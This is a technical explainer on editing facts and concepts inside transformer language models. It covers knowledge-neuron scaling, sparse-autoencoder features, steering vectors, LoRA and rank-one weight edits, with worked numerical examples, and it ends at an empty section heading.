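# Editing facts and concepts inside neural networks: locality, linearity and propagation

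## Hidden states, neurons, features and the tests of an edit

Model editing means changing a trained neural network so that its output changes on one fact or concept, without retraining it. Most of the research concerns language models, which take text and assign a probability to every possible next word. Researchers edit these models partly to correct errors, since retraining a large model is expensive, and partly to test theories of how a network stores what it has learned. Some edits change the weights, which are the numbers learned during training, while others change only the activations, which are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input.

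In a well-known example, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit changed a single weight matrix of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When prompted with the start of a sentence about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model described a train journey to Rome. It completed a sentence about what stands across from the Tower with the Vatican. Neither prompt mentions Rome, so the edit did more than make the model repeat one memorised sentence. If the edit works well, the model places the Tower in Rome however the question is worded, gives answers consistent with Rome when they depend on the Tower's location, and still places the Louvre in Paris.

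A concept edit has a less exact target. In *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) strengthened emotions such as anger in text generated by the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One of their prompts describes a morning that starts with a favourite breakfast and breaks off at "You feel"; in an angrier continuation, the person is frustrated at getting too little sleep. No single word is the right answer, so they had GPT-4 score the text's emotional intensity from 1 to 10 with and without the edit, and counted a higher score after the edit as success. A good edit would make text angrier across many prompts, by an amount the user can set, while keeping it fluent and on topic.

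Facts and concepts differ in form as targets of an edit. Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A fact edit replaces the object o with a new one, o*. A concept such as anger has no such triple. Han and colleagues argue that a concept combines too much knowledge to be captured fully by any list of separate facts. Storing many true statements about anger in a model would not necessarily make its prose angrier.

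### The hidden state as a running sum

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the network holds one such vector per token, the hidden state h, and every layer adds to it:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + W_{\text{down}}\, n^{(l)}$$

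Here l numbers the layers, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and W_down n is the output of its feed-forward part. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory, because each layer adds to it without overwriting what is there. If an edit adds a vector to the sum at layer 20, the vector is still in the sum at layer 21, where the next attention and feed-forward parts take it as input.

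Attention moves information between tokens by computing its output for each token from the hidden states of that token and earlier ones. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Its input z is a normalised copy of the hidden state, rescaled to a standard size, so the effect of adding a vector to the hidden state depends on how large that vector is relative to the rest of the hidden state. An up-projection matrix W_up maps z to a longer vector, typically four times as long, and a nonlinear function σ such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) gives the activations n = σ(W_up z). The down-projection matrix W_down then maps n back to the length of the hidden state.

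After the last layer L, the model computes a score for each word w in its vocabulary as the dot product of that word's own vector u_w with the normalised hidden state γ(h). The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when one compares two words:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{Rome})}{p(\text{Paris})} = (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot \gamma(h^{(L)})$$

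The left side is the log-odds of Rome over Paris. Unlike the probabilities, it changes in direct proportion to any change in the normalised final state. An edit that adds 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. If Rome and Paris are the only candidates, this raises Rome's probability from 50 to 88 percent in one context and from 1 to about 7 percent in another. The proportionality is exact only at this last step, because the effect of an edit at an earlier layer must first pass through the nonlinear functions in between.

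### What one neuron stores

A neuron, in what follows, is one entry n_i of the feed-forward activations. It has its own row k_i in the up-projection and its own column v_i in the down-projection, so the feed-forward output is a weighted sum of columns:

$$W_{\text{down}}\, n = \sum_i n_i v_i, \qquad n_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot z)$$

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret this sum as a memory. The row k_i is a key, which matches certain inputs, and the column v_i is a value, which the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to the match. They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns, and the students found at least one for every key.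 A key in layer 1 matched text ending in the word "substitutes", while one in layer 13 matched text ending in a range of times. Patterns in the lower layers mostly involved wording, and those from layer 10 upwards mostly involved meaning.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of next words and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the key's strongest example. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent of neurons, compared with the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

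Other findings complicate editing a concept through a single neuron. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, so changing one neuron affects several kinds of text. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it, so the output came from the combination. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole pattern of activations n as the key for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and W_down as the table that maps it to a value.

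### Superposition

One explanation for neurons that respond to several patterns is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made the idea prominent, demonstrated superposition in very small networks and called it "very unclear" how far the results carry over to real ones.

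Suppose each feature i has a direction w_i and a strength f_i, and the hidden state is their sum, h = Σ f_i w_i. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so with more features some must overlap. Anyone who measures feature j by taking the dot product with w_j then gets

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j \lVert w_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The second term is interference from the other features present, and edits cause the same kind of interference. Adding α w_j to the hidden state to strengthen feature j also shifts the measurement of every other feature k by α(w_k · w_j). If w_j and w_k have length one and a dot product of 0.1, an edit of strength α = 10 shifts the measurement of feature k by 1.

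Networks can tolerate overlap because most features are absent most of the time. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the smallest case, two features in one dimension. If the features point in opposite directions, the hidden state is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both occur together. The error vanishes as the features become rarer, whereas a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that exploit this. They use a nonlinear step to select a few active features from a large dictionary, then rebuild the hidden state from those features.

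However, a neuron with mixed patterns does not prove superposition. For example, two features in a space of two neurons can be at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to each neuron's axis. Each neuron then carries both features, although the features' directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of features rather than by neurons. Editing along directions could in principle separate two features that editing any single neuron could not.

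### Are concepts directions?

Writing h as the sum Σ f_i w_i assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its appeal to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for gender. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way.

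There are counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models of 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a spiral when adding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. The weak version holds, but only because it is such a limited claim. Evidence that sentiment is a direction in one model does not show that anger is a direction in another, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset.

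A small change in how a feature is defined can determine whether a linear classifier can read it accurately from the hidden state. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers predicted each disc's colour with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but reached 99 percent when they predicted whether the disc belonged to the player to move. Linearity also varies across factual relations. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear form for relations whose subject and object often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

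Editing depends on a causal version of the hypothesis, that adding a vector changes the concept in the output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) requires, as part of its definition of a concept's direction, that adding a multiple of the direction raise the probability that the attribute is present. This condition does not limit what else may change. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known proofs cover only the last layer. Many edits, however, act in the middle of the network.

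### Four tests

A fact edit and a concept edit can both be judged on four properties, here applied to the Eiffel Tower.

| Property | Definition | Test question | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the edit produces the intended change on its target inputs | In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Locality | How far unrelated inputs and behaviours stay unchanged | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris, as before |
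| Linearity | How far effects grow in proportion to edit strength, and several edits act as the sum of their separate effects | Does twice the edit strength shift the log-odds of Rome over Paris twice as far? | Yes |
| Propagation | How far the edit spreads to what should change with it | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |

Researchers score reliability in more than one way. *SCAN* (2026), which presents an editing method, requires the new object to be the model's top answer. Meng and colleagues require only that the new object be more probable than the old one, such as Rome being more probable than Paris. Percentages from the two are therefore not comparable. Even a perfect score means little on its own. When Meng and colleagues simply trained GPT-J further on each new statement, every edit succeeded by their measure, but the model then failed on almost 90 percent of questions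 about neighbouring subjects because it had, in effect, learned to answer "Rome" for Paris landmarks in general.

Tests of locality usually compare the edited model with the unedited one, as the definitions in *KLOD* (2026) and *SAKE* (2025) make explicit. If the original model wrongly placed a museum in Lyon, a perfectly local edit to another fact preserves that error. Meng and colleagues found that testing locality with questions about randomly chosen facts detects little of the damage from an edit, because the damage falls mostly on subjects close to the edited one.

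Linearity tests are less common in fact-editing benchmarks, where an edit usually either succeeds or fails. Linearity matters more for concepts, because users want to predict roughly what happens when they increase anger by half, and to get both anger and formality when they add the two together.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) is the standard treatment of propagation for facts. It defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of other facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the altered world. Because location is transitive, a model edited to place the Tower in Rome must also place it in Italy. Some edits have far larger ripple effects than others. Moving Rome itself to France, for example, would change the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city's inhabitants. Other researchers call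 much the same property portability. For a concept, propagation means that related words move together, so an anger edit raises "furious" as well as "angry".

An edit should leave some related facts unchanged (locality) and change others (propagation), and similarity to the edited fact is a poor guide to which should change. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Italy, the Louvre should stay in its city despite its similarity to the Tower, but the Tower's country must become Italy, which had no connection to it before. Two questions about the same subject can also need different treatment. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the edit changes the country where jazz began. The genre that the drummer Hamid Drake plays should stay the same, but the country where that genre began should change. Whether an answer should change therefore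 depends on the relation in the question, and an edit that spread to everything near its target would wrongly change Drake's genre.

Often there is no agreed answer to what else should change after an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists among its open problems that some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for the Paris world's fair of 1889. If an edit puts the Tower in Rome, the fair may have taken place there, or someone may have moved the Tower afterwards, and the edit doesn't specify which. Logic gives even less guidance for concepts. If an edit to the concept of anger also makes text sadder, whether that counts as propagation or leakage depends on what the user wanted.

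## One additive formula for the different kinds of edit

Because the hidden state is a running sum, an edit at one layer adds some vector Δh to it, whether the edit scales a neuron, changes a sparse feature, adds a steering vector or alters a weight matrix. Writing out Δh for each method shows, before any experiment, which inputs the edit will affect, how strongly, and in which direction it will move the hidden state.

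### What each method adds

Neuron j contributes n_j v_j to the hidden state, its activation times its column of the down-projection. If a user multiplies the activation by β, the contribution becomes βn_j v_j, and the other neurons contribute what they did before. The difference is

$$\Delta h = (\beta - 1)\, n_j v_j$$

Setting β = 2 adds a second copy of the neuron's usual contribution, and setting β = 0 removes the contribution. Han and colleagues scale several hundred neurons at once, so Δh is the sum of one such term per neuron.

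A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes the whole hidden state h as a list of feature activations, c = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), and decodes them as W₂c + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the decoder direction f_i of one feature, so changing that feature's activation by Δc_i changes the rebuilt state by Δc_i f_i. Scaling the activation by a factor α gives Δc_i = (α − 1)c_i. Han and colleagues instead clamp it, setting it to a constant C, which gives Δc_i = C − c_i.

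Steering has the simplest formula, Δh = kv. Han and colleagues compute v as the mean difference between hidden states for examples that express an emotion and for examples that do not. They then multiply v by a coefficient k and add the result to the hidden state at every step of generation.

Han and colleagues compare these formulas and argue that an SAE edit adds more precise information than the other edits, because its decoder directions come from training on sparse reconstruction. Nobody trained the columns of the down-projection to line up with human concepts, and the steering vector comes from raw hidden states, so it may carry anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. The argument may be right, but it depends on how good the dictionary is, since the formulas would look the same if every f_i were a random direction.

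Edits to weights need a more general formula. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the fact that most of a transformer's components are linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix W and may add a constant vector b, called the bias. They write an edit as a change to both:

$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\, h_{\text{in}} + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

Subtracting the original output leaves

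$$\Delta h = m_1\, \Delta W\, h_{\text{in}} + m_2\, \Delta b$$

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the edit strength. Xu and colleagues call this a dynamic weight update, because a user can vary them while the model runs. For a steering vector, ΔW is zero and Δb is the vector. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changes W, and also b if the layer has one. If the layer is the down-projection, h_in is the list of neuron activations n, and the output goes into the hidden state.

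LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and common form of fine-tuning, restricts ΔW to a product BA of two thin matrices. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the rank r. At rank one, A is a single row a and B is a single column d, so

$$\Delta W\, h_{\text{in}} = (a \cdot h_{\text{in}})\, d$$

The edit adds the fixed vector d in proportion to how well the input matches a. Scaling a neuron is a special case. Multiplying the activation n_j by β has the same effect as multiplying column v_j by β, which is a rank-one change whose row a selects only neuron j.

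The methods differ widely in how many parameters they can adjust. For a down-projection that maps 16,384 activations to 4,096 dimensions, a full ΔW has about 67 million parameters, a rank-one change has 20,480 and a steering vector has 4,096. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning, LoRA and steering gave response curves of similar shape as they raised the edit strength in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters.

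The formula of Xu and colleagues does not cover SAE edits. A feature's activation passes through a ReLU, so it stays at zero for many inputs and rises only past a threshold. No fixed ΔW and Δb reproduce that behaviour on all inputs.

### Gates and directions

Each of these edits, when it involves a single neuron, feature, key or vector, has the form

$$\Delta h(x) = g(x)\, d$$

Here x is the text up to the current token, the edit direction d is a fixed vector, and the gate g(x) is a number that determines how much of d the edit adds on input x. Neither Han and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues use the symbols d and g, but their formulas can be written this way by separating the part that depends on the input from the part that does not.

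| Edit | Edit strength | Gate g(x) | Edit direction d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron scaling | Multiplier β | (β − 1) n_j(x) | Neuron's column v_j of the down-projection |
| Feature scaling | Multiplier α | (α − 1) c_i(x) | Decoder direction f_i |
| Feature clamping | Target value C | C − c_i(x) | Decoder direction f_i |
| Steering vector | Coefficient k | k | Steering vector v |
| Rank-one edit to the down-projection | Coefficient m | m (a · n(x)), the match between the input's activations and the key a | Output vector chosen for the edit |

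Scaling can only amplify or reduce what the model has already computed. If a feature is absent from an input, c_i(x) is zero and no multiplier can add it. Clamping, by contrast, has its largest gate where the feature is absent. The gate shrinks as the feature's activation approaches C and turns negative above C, where the clamp weakens the feature. A steering vector's gate does not depend on the input.

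A rank-one edit is scaled by a dot product with the input. This is rarely exactly zero, so the edit usually adds at least a little of its direction even on unrelated text. When the dot product is negative, the edit pushes opposite to the intended direction. ReLU neurons and SAE features avoid both problems on inputs where their activation is exactly zero.

Scaling and clamping are the same edit when the goal is to remove a feature. Scaling by α = 0 and clamping to C = 0 both give the gate −c_i(x), which is zero where the feature was absent. A clamp affects many more inputs when it strengthens a concept than when it deletes one, because strengthening also changes inputs where the concept was absent.

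In every row of the table, the gate changes by a constant amount for each unit of edit strength, so all five methods have a linear effect at the edited layer. Any nonlinearity in the model's response must come from later steps, such as the normalisation and nonlinear functions in the layers above or the final softmax.

### A worked example

Suppose one neuron and one sparse feature both respond to anger. The neuron fires at 2 and the feature at 3 on input A, a letter of complaint. The neuron fires at 0.1 and the feature at 0 on input B, a recipe. All directions have length one.

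| Edit | Added on A (complaint) | Added on B (recipe) |
|---|---|---|
| Double the neuron (β = 2) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Double the feature (α = 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Clamp the feature to 10 (C = 10) | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Steer with k = 5 | 5 | 5 |

Doubling the neuron barely affects the recipe, and doubling the feature does not affect it at all. The clamp affects the recipe, where anger was absent, more than the complaint. Steering moves both texts by the same amount.

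The edits also affect the gap between the two texts differently. The feature starts at 3 on the complaint and 0 on the recipe. Doubling gives 6 and 0, which widens the gap. If the steering vector points along the feature's direction, steering gives 8 and 5, which preserves it. Clamping gives 10 and 10, so the hidden state no longer shows, along this direction, which text was angry.

For a rank-one edit, the result depends on the key. If the key comes from the complaint's activations and the user sets the strength so that the gate is 1 on the complaint (A), the gate on the recipe (B) might be 0.2, depending on how strongly the recipe activates the same neurons.

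A sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, so clamping it is mostly like adding a steering vector. On the recipe, clamping the feature to 10 and steering along f_i with k = 10 add exactly the same vector. This weakens an argument that Han and colleagues make for SAEs. They attribute the SAE edit's better performance to its flexibility, since its change varies from token to token while a steering vector stays constant. But under the simple formula, the change varies only on tokens where the feature was already active. A better direction would explain the advantage equally well, and a term that the simple formula omits might too.

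### What the formula leaves out

The omitted term is the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE rebuilds the hidden state only approximately, so h = W₂c + b₂ + ε(x), where ε(x) is the part it fails to capture. Han and colleagues replace the hidden state with the edited reconstruction, which removes this part along with making the intended change:

$$\Delta h(x) = (C - c_i(x))\, f_i - \varepsilon(x)$$

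Their formula for the change keeps only the first term. They do not measure the second, but a rough calculation shows it could matter. If a hidden state has length 100 and the SAE captures 90 percent of its squared length, the error has length √1000, or about 32, while the clamp in the example above adds a vector of length 7 or 10. Even if the user set C to the feature's existing activation, so that the intended change was zero, the replacement would still disturb the model.

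The fix is to compute only the intended change, (C − c_i(x))f_i, and add it to the original hidden state. This preserves the SAE's reconstruction error, so the simple formula is exact. Without this step, an experiment on an SAE edit measures the combined effect of strengthening the feature and deleting whatever the SAE missed.

The same term appears in a calculation that Han and colleagues use to compare methods. To find which neuron changes would have produced a given change in the hidden state, they multiply the hidden-state change by a pseudo-inverse of the down-projection (a matrix that undoes the projection as nearly as possible). For the SAE, they use the full difference between the reconstruction and the original state, so some of the neurons they identify may reflect the SAE's errors and have little to do with the emotion.

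The formula for neurons also needs a correction in some models. Gemma 3, for example, normalises the output of the feed-forward part before adding it to the hidden state (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025, *Transmuting prompts into weights*). If two neurons contribute 3 and 4 units at right angles to each other, normalising the total to length one scales their contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the first neuron's raw contribution gives 6 and 4, which normalise to 0.83 and 0.55. The first neuron's final contribution therefore rises by less than 40 percent, and the second's falls by almost a third even though the edit didn't change that neuron.

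Edits with many parts do not fit a single gate and direction. Any matrix change of rank r is a sum of r rank-one changes, each with its own gate and direction:

$$\Delta h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} g_i(x)\, d_i$$

Different inputs open different gates, so the overall direction of the change depends on the input. The same is true of scaling several hundred neurons.

Han and colleagues call the change made by fine-tuning "difficult to locate" because it affects the whole network. But in their experiments they trained only one layer's down-projection. The change at that layer is exactly ΔW_down n(x), so its location is known, and the difficulty comes from the number of directions it involves. Fine-tuning every layer also alters the input each layer receives from the layers below, so no single term describes the result.

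### When a weight change is equivalent to a vector

Any weight edit changes the hidden state by some vector on each input, which raises the question of whether one could add that vector directly and leave the weights alone. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, answer it for small changes to the feed-forward part. They compare two ways of changing its output W_down σ(W_up z). Adding a small vector Δz to the input changes the output by approximately

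$$W_{\text{down}} \left[ \sigma'(W_{\text{up}} z) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, \Delta z) \right]$$

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Changing the weights a little changes the output by approximately

$$\Delta W_{\text{down}}\, n + W_{\text{down}} \left[ \sigma'(W_{\text{up}} z) \odot (\Delta W_{\text{up}}\, z) \right]$$

The bracketed terms have the same form and are equal whenever W_up Δz = ΔW_up z. The remaining term, ΔW_down n, has no counterpart in the first formula, because the vector enters before the down-projection. Adding a vector after the feed-forward part can supply this term. Adila and colleagues derive the same result for the gated feed-forward layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which have two up-projections.

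Both formulas are first-order approximations, so they ignore terms that depend on the square of the change, which are negligible for tiny edits but not for large ones. For example, ReLU's slope is zero at an input of −1, so the approximation predicts that raising a neuron's input from there by 3 has no effect. The neuron's output actually rises from 0 to 2. Adila and colleagues describe the link as "local and first-order" and warn that it may break when edits are large.

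They also show that fine-tuning a block and editing its output can achieve different things. A block's output is the sum of its input x and a nonlinear function of x, so x + ReLU(x) can serve as a one-dimensional model. It maps 1 to 2 and −1 to −1. Fine-tuning can make it map 1 to 4 without changing the output for −1, by reweighting the ReLU part to give x + 3 ReLU(x). A linear adapter placed after the block can only multiply the whole sum by a number, so to map 1 to 4 it must double every output, which sends −1 to −2. A fixed steering vector must add 2 to every output, which sends −1 to 1. However, the adapter and the vector can change the output for −1, while fine-tuning the ReLU part cannot.

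In their experiments, Adila and colleagues used "steering" to mean more than adding a fixed vector. They trained a small rank-8 adapter at every layer to compute an addition from the current hidden state. They placed it after the whole block because the feed-forward part accounted for only 40 to 70 percent of the size of a block's output in a small Llama model. Across six benchmarks and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adapters' accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04 percent as many parameters. This shows that additions to the hidden state can be enough for these tasks, although similar accuracy does not mean that the adapters reproduced what fine-tuning did inside the model.

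Their smaller variants come close to directly testing how much an input-dependent gate helps. One variant trained a single fixed vector per layer, so its gate was constant. Another trained a rank-one adapter per layer, which also adds one direction, but the amount depends on the hidden state. The table gives each variant's average accuracy relative to full fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-one adapter |
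|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 points | −0.9 points |

The variable gate helped in three of four models. Llama-3.2-1B was the exception because of one benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, where the rank-one adapter did 5.6 points worse than the fixed vector.

If weight edits and additions to the hidden state can do different things, training both together should beat training either alone. Adila and colleagues found that the two tended to learn the same directions unless a constraint kept them at right angles. Even with that constraint, the practical gain from combining them has been small so far. The combination was the sole best method in three of nine pairings of model and benchmark, by at most 0.6 points, and tied for best in two more.

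Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn the equivalence into a procedure for converting a trained weight edit into a steering vector. They multiply the weight edit by a strength s and ask how the hidden state begins to change as s rises from zero:

$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + s\, d(x), \qquad d(x) = \left. \frac{\partial h'(x, s)}{\partial s} \right|_{s=0}$$

The direction d(x) still depends on the input, so they average it over many prompts to get one fixed vector. They prove a bound on the error from each step. The error from truncating the formula at first order is at most proportional to s² and to the curvature of the hidden state as s changes, so halving the strength cuts the bound to a quarter or less. The error from averaging depends on how varied the prompts are and how fast d(x) changes between them. A weight edit therefore converts well if it does much the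 same thing to every input, and badly if it acts on only a few inputs, as an edit to a single fact should.

Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. They trained a LoRA adapter for each style in three models, converted the adapters to vectors and applied the vectors alone and in combination at one layer. A classifier detected the requested styles 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent for the best of five existing steering methods. Most of this advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the scores were 64.7 and 25.4 percent. The lead on Gemma-4-E2B was 0.7 percentage points.

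The method that averaged 46.4 percent also adjusts how the adapters combine, to reduce curvature. Without this adjustment the average fell to 42.6 percent, which fits the theory, although nearly all of the difference again came from the Qwen model. When Kunda and colleagues left the combined adapters in the weights instead of converting them to vectors, the outputs showed the requested styles 79.9 percent of the time. The gap between 79.9 and 46.4 percent overstates what the conversion loses, because the weight edits acted at every layer and the vectors at only one.

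Going the other way, from a change in activations to a change in weights, gives an exact result for a single token. Mazzawi and colleagues start from the effect of an instruction in the prompt. Let a be the attention output for some token without the instruction, and a + δ the output with it. They add to the up-projection the rank-one matrix

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_{\text{up}}\, \delta\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

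Multiplying ΔW by a gives W_up δ, so the edited matrix produces W_up(a + δ), exactly as if the instruction were there. Adding δ to the bias accounts for the path that bypasses the feed-forward part. In a standard transformer block the match is exact however large δ is, so the first-order limit does not apply. But the patch fits only that token. For another token, with attention output a′, the matrix adds W_up δ multiplied by the gate (a · a′)/‖a‖². The gate is 1 when a′ equals a and 0 when the two are at right angles. For most tokens its value is something else, unrelated to the instruction's effect on them.

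A lasting edit has to work for many tokens, so Mazzawi and colleagues look for the fixed patch that minimizes the total squared error over a set of examples. When the patch is a vector, the solution is the mean of the differences δ. This gives a reason for the usual way of computing steering vectors, which is to average differences between hidden states. When the patch is a matrix, the solution is a sum of rank-one terms, corrected for the overlap between the examples' attention outputs.

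On Gemma 3 1B, ten examples were enough for a fixed patch to replace the instruction to add or multiply three single-digit numbers with no loss of accuracy. The patches did worse when the model had to retrieve facts. With an instruction in the prompt, the model named the right capital for a country, or the right country for a capital, 79 percent of the time. With a patch instead of the instruction, it did so 47.6 percent of the time. Mazzawi and colleagues also wrote made-up dictionaries into the weights. With 32 entries, the patched model answered 91 percent of queries correctly when the wording matched the queries used to compute the patch. Accuracy fell to 42.7 percent when they reworded the queries, which they attribute to overfitting to particular prompt structures. The gate could explain this, since new wording changes the attention outputs and hence how strongly each part of the patch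 activates.

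## Scaling individual neurons

Multiplying a neuron's activation by β adds (β − 1)n_j v_j to the hidden state, but using this to edit a fact requires knowing which neurons to scale. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to find the neurons associated with a given fact. They studied BERT-base, a small model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. For each fact, their method selects about four, which they call knowledge neurons.

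### Finding the neurons for a fact

The procedure starts from a prompt and its answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a gap, and "Dublin". Let n̄_i be the normal activation of neuron i at the gap, and let P(a) be the probability that the model gives to "Dublin" with that activation fixed at a. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar n_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(t\,\bar n_i)}{\partial n_i}\, dt$$

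As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral accumulates the slope of the probability along the way. This technique, called integrated gradients, catches effects that the slope at the end would miss. If a neuron lifts the probability of "Dublin" from 10 to 99 percent, the curve may be nearly flat by the time it reaches 99, and the slope there would suggest that the neuron hardly matters. In practice Dai and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 evenly spaced activations:

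$$\text{Attr}_i \approx \frac{\bar n_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar n_i\right)}{\partial n_i}$$

Only one neuron changes in the formula as written, so the integral equals P(n̄_i) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 50 percent normally and 30 percent with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.2.

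For each prompt, Dai and colleagues select the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score. They repeat this for several paraphrases of the fact and keep the neurons selected in at least about 70 percent of them. They then adjust that percentage until the facts of a relation have an average of two to five neurons each, so the small number of neurons per fact is partly built into the method.

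The paraphrases are meant to filter out neurons that respond to wording or grammar. But every paraphrase has the same answer, so the filter cannot remove a neuron that merely promotes the word "Dublin". Ignoring the final normalisation, a neuron directly adds n_i(u_Dublin · v_i) to that word's score. This contribution is large whenever the neuron is active and its column points along the word's vector, regardless of what activated the neuron. A neuron that helps the model recognise Ireland scores well only if later layers turn its output into "Dublin". If it does this at the token "Ireland", it gets no score, because the procedure scores only the neurons at the gap. This bias towards neurons close to the output may help explain why most knowledge neurons were found in the top layers.

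### Zeroing and doubling

Dai and colleagues tested the neurons on 27,738 facts from 34 relations. Setting the activations to zero (β = 0) lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them (β = 2) raised it by 31 percent. For comparison, they also tested neurons chosen only by how active they were. Zeroing those lowered the probability by 1.5 percent, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3 percent.

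The near-equal effects of zeroing and doubling suggest that the response is roughly linear over this range, although averages can hide curves that bend in opposite directions. The drop from zeroing was expected, since the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The drop is also relative, so an answer that starts at 90 percent and loses 29 percent of that value still has a probability of 64 percent, and the model would still give it.

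A test on text from the web was less circular. In sentences that mentioned a fact's subject, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the missing word was the fact's answer and 0.019 when the missing word was chosen at random. But a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context would show the same difference. Individual examples are better evidence that some neurons respond to the relation. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but did not fire on one about enjoying Dublin in Ireland's "famed city".

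Different facts also share some knowledge neurons. On average, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. A multiplier acts on a neuron's activation regardless of what caused it, so zeroing a neuron to weaken one fact also weakens every other fact that relies on that neuron.

Dai and colleagues used this overlap to try to erase a whole relation. They took the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set those neurons' columns to zero. For places of birth, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 107 percent on prompts about that relation and by 1 percent on other prompts. For work locations, the increases were 141 and 10 percent.

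Scaling can strengthen or weaken an answer, but replacing "Dublin" with another city requires a new direction. Dai and colleagues therefore changed the columns themselves, subtracting the old answer's word vector e_old and adding eight times the new one's:

$$\Delta h(x) = \sum_j n_j(x)\,(8\, e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

The neuron's activation still gates the edit, so the edit affects the output whenever the neuron is active. Editing only neurons shared by fewer than 10 percent of the relation's facts was meant to limit the damage to other facts. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when random neurons were edited.

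### The dispute over what the neurons store

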